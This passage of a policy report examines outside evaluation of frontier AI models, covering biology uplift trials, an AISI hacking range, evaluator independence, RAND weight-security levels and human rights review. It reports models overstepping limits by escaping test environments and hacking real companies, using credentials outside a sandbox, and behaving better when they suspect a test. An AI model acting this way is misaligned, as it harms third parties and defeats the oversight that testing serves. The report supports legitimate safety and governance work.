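| Modelling and designing genetic sequences, automated | Above the 75th percentile of human participants, below the best | The 75th percentile, then the best human |
| Red-teaming by more than a dozen biology experts | Median of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4; nobody gave a 4 | Median of 2 for the lower threshold; a third of experts giving a 4 for the higher |
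| Uplift trial on a virus protocol | Average of 4.3 critical failures out of 18 | Fewer than 1.8 |
| Uplift trial on catastrophic scenarios | No plan both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed | One such plan |

The model met most of the thresholds on the automated tests but fell short of those in both uplift trials. The experts' comments help explain the difference, because they describe faults that tests with fixed answers rarely reveal. The experts found that the model could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session, but it chose complicated methods over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on bad ideas without challenging them.

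In the virus trial, biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult virus described in the scientific literature. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. The Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group, and averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures.

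Two details complicate that result. First, in five runs without a human partner, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists averaged with its help. Their expertise seems to have added little, at least on paper, which raises concerns about what a less qualified person could do with the model. Second, the samples were small, so differences between groups should be read cautiously. An earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group using its successor, perhaps partly because the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

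Anthropic said it was hard to be confident about the lower threshold, so it applied its strong classifiers and access controls. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. The tests support that judgement reasonably well, since the failures were consistent across red-teaming and both trials. They are weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is in practice, because nobody tried a protocol in a laboratory. Anthropic acknowledges that hands-on skill and the difficulty of getting materials are hard to measure, and it is funding longer studies.

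The wording of the threshold was also a problem. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the relevant teams by making them more productive. It applied a stricter meaning, roughly the continuous help of a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the policy to match. The stricter meaning is sensible, but the company wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests and interpreted both. An outside assessor would have had to agree to a meaning before the results came in.

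Similar questions came up with Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes graders' estimates that reproducing its users' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that the model had not reached the higher threshold but asked Anthropic to specify what number would have. Without a specified number, a company can dismiss each new increase as too small to matter, even if scores keep rising from model to model.

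### GPT-6 Astra on a hardened network

AISI spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it had no planted attack route. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to beat the range.

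AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Each model started on a machine connected to the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. It had no login credentials and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI gave the models this objective and no other guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Both Astra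 models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

A router in AISI's test was misconfigured, so the models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore strong evidence of what these models can do from inside a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could get in. The error can't account for the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, presumably with the same advantage. AISI plans to fix the error and test models from both outside and inside the network.

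Zero Energy's machines ran automated security software, but the network also had no person or AI system watching for intruders and responding to them. In the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, a real security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the intrusion. The network was small, had no real users or cloud services, and lacked one standard Windows protection, which had not worked well in the simulation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

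Other limits may have led the test to understate the danger. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved their performance. AISI said the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it reported, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Haigh thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British organisations on their own.

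A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, which is a release threshold, by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tested something close to that, and OpenAI already classed both Astra models as Critical. The result does not apply to the public versions, which have safeguards, so a reviewer still needs a separate test of how well those safeguards resist attack. Haigh expects open-weight models to gain this ability during 2027, after which restricting the Astra models would no longer keep it from attackers.

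The review of every powerful general model should include hacking tests, even if the developer did not train the model for hacking. After testing GPT-5.5, AISI concluded that hacking skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

### What makes an assessor independent

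Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. This definition leaves out some practical matters, including who picks the evaluator, and both Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own.

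Payment is an obvious weak point in independent testing. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, which works inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. As Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

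An assessor's choice of tests can matter as much as its funding. AISI designed Zero Energy itself. METR can set its own priorities for an assessment of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, but only within one large training run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It also built or helped to build several of the automated tests that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview. SecureBio's expertise is valuable, but another group would be better placed to question the quality of those tests.

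Assessors need access to staff as well as to models and documents. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups of embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because staff can tell assessors what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the approved list.

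The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why independent reviewers need enough time. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The work took six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after reporting gaps in the data, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. On the original schedule, they would have written their report without the more complete set.

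Evaluators' freedom to publish has caused the most argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. More than 200 researchers signed a letter demanding independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Even under a generous contract, an assessor risks not being invited back by the company.

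### Short tests, government testing, audits and embedded evaluators

Outside assessors have traditionally run a short test of a nearly finished model just before launch. This can catch a dangerous hacking or biological capability, but it is poorly suited to harm that arises earlier, during training or internal use. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model, which assessors cannot learn by testing the model alone.

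Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but AISI and CAISI, the American testing body, still need access to unreleased models. CAISI gets it through voluntary agreements. Government tests can also be very short. AISI tested a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month. The result became public on 1 December. OpenAI may have had it sooner, but customers and the organisations at risk did not. The EU's Code of Practice puts some pressure on developers by calling on them to give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune (2026).

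*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes full audits, in which outside auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information. AVERI, a nonprofit institute founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, launched alongside the paper. The audits would cover internal use of models, information security and the way a company makes safety decisions. Each would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels meaning greater confidence in the findings. The paper recommends the lowest level, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI generally.

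Two reviews of the same Anthropic report show why labels would help. METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Two weeks later, METR published a review of another section after seeing extensive private data. Both reviews carry METR's name, so a casual reader could easily give them equal weight.

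The later review also shows the benefit of deep access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An assessor who could see only the finished report would have had little basis for disputing Anthropic's position on the threshold.

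On 15 October, Anthropic announced what it calls employee-like access for METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. This makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is, as Anthropic partly admits, because a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination.

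OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access, but thezvi argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that short pilots with limited staff contact do not provide it. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. thezvi still welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and chose credible groups.

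| Assessment | Time | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Four days for Zero Energy | Pre-release model, cyber safeguards disabled | AISI published its own report |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's misalignment risks | A lightweight review | Internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR inside Anthropic | Continuing | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can criticise in public |
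| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Four months, six people | Selected models, training records and approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and results | No public results on models used only internally |

Anthropic gives SecureBio and Accenture less freedom than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, where SecureBio starts, need Anthropic's approval to publish. A developer that advertises its embedded evaluators should therefore say which tier they are in.

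Before a major release of a model with a dangerous capability, a developer should want both a short government test and a review by an embedded team. AISI can build a hard test once and use it on models from several companies. METR's staff, embedded at Anthropic, can find out whether the company tested the right model and paid attention to the results. The embedded team should start work during training.

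### How testing goes wrong

Rushed testing is the easiest fault to spot if the assessor publishes dates. The warning signs are a test that ends days before launch or data that arrives on the assessor's last visit. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic admitted finding oversights late in its evaluation process that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, so it had time to correct them, which it might not have had on a fixed launch schedule.

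Weak elicitation is harder to see because it produces a reassuring score. One sign is a large jump in the score when somebody tries a better scaffold, as with Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding task. Another is performance that is still improving when the computing budget runs out, which means the score reflects the budget more than the model's ability. A report should give the tools, the number of attempts and the tokens used, so that another group can try harder.

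A saturated test is one that leading models nearly always pass, so it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. Mythos Preview beat the top human marks on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer gave evidence that a model was below the threshold, and relied more on trends and staff opinions, though it described the trends as noisy and the opinions as unreliable. Zero Energy now has a similar problem, since GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect record that a better model could only match.

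Tests with several levels of difficulty stay useful for longer as models improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a private evaluator of AI hacking, reports that the model solved 63 per cent of easy challenges on real software and hardware, 30 per cent of medium ones, 39 per cent of hard ones and none of the elite ones. Because the elite challenges remain unsolved, the test can still measure a stronger model. The model scored higher on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that what people find difficult is an imperfect guide to what a model will find difficult.

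Sometimes testers examine a snapshot, a version saved during training, that differs from the model people will use. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot because the trials took so long, then used automated tests to check that the released version had comparable abilities. That is a reasonable compromise, but a snapshot can understate or overstate the released model's abilities. AISI's first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, while a newer one finished in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed an industrial control range that no model had solved before. In another case, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than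 the one Anthropic released.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. In more than 1,800 scenarios set in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Some of this improvement may have come from the model recognising the test. Testers can make scenarios more like ordinary work, inspect the model's internal activity for signs of suspicion, and compare test results with records of actual use.

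A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. If it fails or behaves impeccably, a tester has to consider whether it would have acted differently outside a test.

### Developers' replies on cost and confidentiality

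Good testing takes skilled people and time that developers would rather spend on the next release. Computing costs are a poor excuse for skipping hacking tests. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run on the Zero Energy range cost $168, though building the range took five months. This favours shared tests, which spread the cost of building them over several developers and let outsiders compare their models. Uplift trials are harder to share because each new model needs new participants, and it would be reasonable to save them for models that do well on cheaper tests.

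Developers have a stronger case on confidentiality. Anthropic argues that some information about its models would help malicious users and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Companies also worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, they have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The METR team at Anthropic already works separately from METR colleagues on other projects with the company. OpenAI says that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet, and the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

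The information a developer wants to keep secret is often the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern, especially in a report about how to speed up AI research. But readers still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

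METR was at least able to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rights let readers see where the published evidence has gaps. A regulator or second assessor, bound by the same secrecy, could also read the redacted passages and say publicly whether they support the conclusions.

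## Independent assessment of the developer's own security

A developer that restricts a model has to control every way of reaching it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who steals the weights can distribute an unrestricted version. Someone who gets in through a supplier can also use the model without applying for access. A release review therefore needs the results of an outside assessment of the developer's own security before anyone decides on a restricted release.

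### What an assessor inspects

An assessor begins by finding every copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, hosted access, and computers that another organisation runs. If a copy in one setting is forgotten, someone could steal the weights from there even if the other settings are protected. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected the practice to decline.

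The assessor should next check which people and automated accounts can access those copies. Most staff who work with the weights need to run the model but never need to copy it, so a developer can give them software that lets them run it without copying it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number of authorised people to, for example, the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. An assessor should ask for the list of authorised people and accounts and test some of the accounts on it.

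The assessor next examines the developer's suppliers: cloud companies, makers of chips and software, and contractors who label data or test models. The assessor should ask whether the developer's plans cover a cloud provider's own staff and executives, who may control the machines that hold the weights. The developer's employees are also a risk because they can take bribes, give in to threats or leave with a grudge. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger. The assessor looks at how the developer vets people and whether one person acting alone could copy a model.

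Test environments need a separate inspection, because developers run models there with safeguards switched off and often with access to hacking tools. The assessor then checks that the logs record every sensitive use of the weights, that an intruder cannot alter the logs, and that someone reads them soon enough to act. Finally, the assessor tests the developer's response to a breach, preferably with a drill. The developer should be able to cut off a supplier or shut down a running copy of the model within hours, and should know whom to tell.

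Even when a developer protects a model's weights well, others can copy the model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, known as distillation, or by obtaining the research know-how behind it. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu used distillation to copy hacking abilities from leading American models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data such campaigns collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Know-how is harder to contain than weights, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), because an employee can pass some of it on in a brief conversation.

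### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting known software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels with help from 32 experts. Each level is based on which attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of the protections RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, fairly frequent software updates |
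| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, checks on suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that limits copying, stringent approval for access to the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware that shields the weights during use, four layers |
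| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight layers |

Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it. Higher levels add more layers because strong attackers may know of flaws that the defenders don't, so the developer has to assume that some of its protections will fail. Extra spending on one kind of protection doesn't make up for a gap in another, since a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

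The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, both concern attacks by states but differ in how often those attacks happen. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run SL4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve SL5 operations for a handful of priorities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet achieve SL5.

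The scale is out of date in one respect. RAND rated attackers on what they could do in 2024, long before GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardened test network. An amateur with a model like that is more capable than the amateurs RAND described. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, predicts that AI will strengthen attackers who have few resources. An assessor should therefore attack the developer's systems with current models as well as checking them against the 2024 list.

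### What developers claim and how others rate them

Anthropic's own level 3 protections are easily confused with RAND's SL3, which covers similar attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list, which includes criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It includes state hackers only when they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic said it expected to need protection against state-level theft later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The paper criticises the company for setting no measurable threshold that its protections had to meet.

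On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3.

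The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 matters because a company at SL3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee, while a company below it may not be able to. Such attackers are far more numerous than elite state teams, although most of the coverage concentrated on Chinese spies. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI responded that model security was one of its main priorities, and Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats required more investment. Neither company gave a security level in the replies reported there.

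### Matching the level to the model

RAND deliberately did not specify which models need which security level. A reviewer can start from the threat statement and ask who would gain most from stealing the model.

A model whose main danger is helping people with basic training make known biological weapons would be most useful to terrorists and criminals, whom SL3 is meant to stop. A state with its own weapons scientists would gain much less from it. A model with the hacking skill of GPT-6.2 Astra calls for at least SL4, because intelligence agencies have an obvious use for it. Thiergart and colleagues give a developer close to fully automating AI research as a primary case for SL5. Someone who stole that developer's model could use it to build better ones.

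If the Financial Times' sources are right, OpenAI is at least one level short for the two Astra models. Anthropic would be in the same position with its Mythos models.

A released model is also harder to protect than one kept in-house. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Customers use a hosted model over the internet, so making it generally available rules out the complete isolation expected at SL5. However, the reviewer can lower the required security level once anyone can download an equally capable model.

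### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Members of a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defensive security work. Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). The group had used the model regularly since 7 April and reportedly still had access at the time of Bloomberg's report.

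One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group could use Mythos Preview, but none of these reports describes a theft of the model's weights. Bloomberg's source said the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It said it had no evidence that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected its own systems.

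The same source said the group had not used the model for hacking, so the known harm is small. The incident is still a problem for anyone who relies on restricted release. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). But this leak came through an evaluation contractor, so counting the partners and their staff would have missed it. The leak doesn't support Lindner's inference that China must already have the model, since using a model through a contractor gives someone much less than holding its weights would. Still, it would be rash to assume that only hobbyists had looked for a way in.

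An assessment before launch should have checked whether a supplier's account could reach any model outside that supplier's contract. The Next Web traces the breach to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls in the supplier's environment. Even a flawless review of Anthropic's headquarters and data centres could have missed that gap. To find it, the assessor would have had to log in at the supplier with an ordinary contractor's account and see what it could access.

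The assessor should also have checked how Anthropic would notice an intruder who made only harmless requests. The group reportedly stayed away from offensive tasks to avoid attention. Monitoring for dangerous requests will not catch such an intruder, so the developer also has to check who is making the requests. Anthropic's statement referred to "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company learned of the problem from outside.

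Every outside evaluator needs access to unreleased models, and each access route is another one to secure. Developers shouldn't use this as an excuse for having fewer evaluators, but the security assessor has to inspect their access too.

### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer and autumn of 2026, four developers and AISI disclosed that models undergoing hacking tests had acted against real targets. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists most of the cases. Anthropic gives its account of its own cases and AISI's in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

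| Disclosed in 2026 | Model | What happened | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Several OpenAI models | They broke into Hugging Face's working systems | They had escaped an isolated test environment |
| 30 July | Claude models | They gained access to the systems of three organisations | An outside tester's environment had a configuration error |
| 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 | It took unauthorised actions on the live internet | AISI had deliberately given it internet access |
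| 5 August | Meta's Muse | It hacked another company | The environment of Irregular, an outside tester, had a configuration error |
| 18 September | Google's Gemini | It hacked three companies in May | Google disclosed the attacks after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei accepted that nobody was hurt in the OpenAI case and that the economic damage was minimal, but he still thought every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. The other cases support his view, because they involved different companies, models and kinds of mistake.

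Isolation was the obvious failure in most of these incidents, but slow detection was nearly as bad. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed 141,000 past test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Google's disclosure came about four months after the attacks. Anthropic had the records, but nobody had acted on them at the time, so an assessor should ask when someone last read the logs as well as whether they exist.

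Several developers also depended on the same supplier. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Irregular was the testing firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One firm's mistake can affect several developers, so one good inspection of that firm could protect them all. AISI's test was supposed to have internet access, so an assessor would instead check how the testers had limited the model's task and who was watching it.

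Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A security assessment can address only the security failure. It can establish whether the test environment would contain a badly behaved model, and it is right to assume bad behavior when the safeguards are off.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and had resumed them by 31 August, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut the number of accounts that could reach model weights or customer data.

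Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now isolate their networks by default, look for flaws beforehand and monitor each test throughout, according to Exame's *Anthropic reforça segurança após Claude acessar sistemas sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic said no model broke out to reach outside systems in the internal tests it reviewed, although models exploited configuration errors in some tests. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic was reviewing its own environments. It said in August that it planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

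### Anthropic's 18,000 fixes

In the November essay announcing a delay to its next training run, Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also set up highly restricted clusters of linked computers to train and run its most sensitive models. Mathur reported that the company plans to move more research into similar environments and is replacing outside software with its own. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

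Amodei called the figure "representative" of what AI tools are finding across the industry. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* agrees, and says that some companies found far more when they scanned their systems with Mythos. The number is hard to interpret because it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain, and a large total could result from either a thorough search or years of carelessness.

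The public can verify almost none of this. An embedded evaluator could check much more by retesting a random sample of the fixed issues, comparing the list of people allowed into the restricted clusters with those who actually use them, and hiring specialists to try to steal a dummy file the size of a model. METR already has access to most of Anthropic's internal systems, but a team that studies model behaviour would need security experts for this work.

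The Financial Times published its report on SL3 four days after the essay. The two accounts are compatible, since Anthropic could fix every flaw in its software and still fall short of SL3 because of its suppliers, its staff or the number of people with access to the weights.

### What stronger security costs

Tighter security slows research. RAND found that SL4 requires sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that would cost the most. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, computers with direct access to the weights would sit in sealed enclaves, each within one building. Staff would have to carry any large transfer between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which the draft concedes might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Researchers would also need to have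 all code tested and signed before it runs near the weights.

A developer can avoid some of that cost by giving the strictest protection only to its most dangerous models. It also has to start early, because secure chips take years to develop and a company can't add a suitable building to a data centre a month before launch.

Secrecy is a less visible drawback. People who know how a developer protects a model are among those best placed to steal it, so a company has good reason not to publish its full security assessment. But a company with poor security could use the same argument to hide the fact. Tighter security could also shut out the evaluators whose work the rest of a release review depends on. Trade secrets already limit what embedded evaluators can see, as thezvi points out. The draft SL5 standard would require the highest level of vetting for anyone who enters the most sensitive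 areas without an escort.

The best compromise is for vetted assessors to work inside the secure area and publish only the security level they tested against, the date, whether suppliers and test environments were in scope, and whether the developer passed. This information would not help a thief much. If it had been published for Anthropic and OpenAI, readers would not have had to rely on two anonymous sources for their security ratings.

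The most serious doubt is whether any company can keep out a determined state. Opinions among RAND's experts ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Experts who spoke to the Financial Times also wanted closer cooperation with the US government, which has classified knowledge of foreign hackers.

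Even if the pessimists are right about the most determined states, SL4 would be worth having, because it would force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations on the theft. Full protection is some way off. The task force behind the draft standard wants developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Until then, the leading developers will be using facilities that were not built to stop a state from stealing their models, even though a state would very much want them.

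## Human rights impact review

A human rights impact review examines whom approved customers might harm with a model, a risk that protecting the model from theft does not address. For example, if a security tester finds that a model can break into a network in 15 hours, a rights reviewer asks whose messages are on that network and who would read them afterwards.

Many of the people an AI model puts at risk never use it. For example, police might use a model to break into the phone of a journalist who has no account with the developer and has probably never heard of the model. Likewise, if a developer gives a powerful defensive tool to only 50 organisations, people who depend on other hospitals or banks remain less well protected, even if none of the 50 misuses it.

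### The UN Guiding Principles

Reviewers usually start from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, every company should respect human rights, look in advance for harm it might cause, and help repair harm it has caused. The principles are not themselves legally binding.

Companies should consider at least the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main UN human rights treaties and the core labour conventions. These cover health, education and fair working conditions as well as privacy and free speech. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide from the nonprofit consultancy BSR, recommends going through the whole list. BSR warns that assessors who start from a ready-made catalogue of AI risks are more likely to miss harms outside their own culture or profession.

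The principles measure the severity of a harm by three factors:

- Scale is how grave the harm is for the person who suffers it.
- Scope is how many people suffer it.
- Remediability is how far anyone can return those people to the situation they were in before, or an equivalent one.

A harm can be severe on one factor alone. Suppose a chatbot reveals the address of a woman who is hiding from a violent former partner. Only one person is at risk, but she could be killed, and nobody can make the address secret again. A billing error that affects a million customers has a far larger scope but is much less severe, because the company can refund the money.

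Under the Guiding Principles, a company that can't address every harm at once should begin with the most severe ones and those that could not be repaired if it waited. Many companies instead rank risks by multiplying probability by cost, which can place an unlikely disaster below a frequent nuisance. One reason to put severity first is that the people who would suffer are seldom those who profit from the release, and a company should not risk a stranger's liberty for its customers' convenience just because the harm is unlikely.

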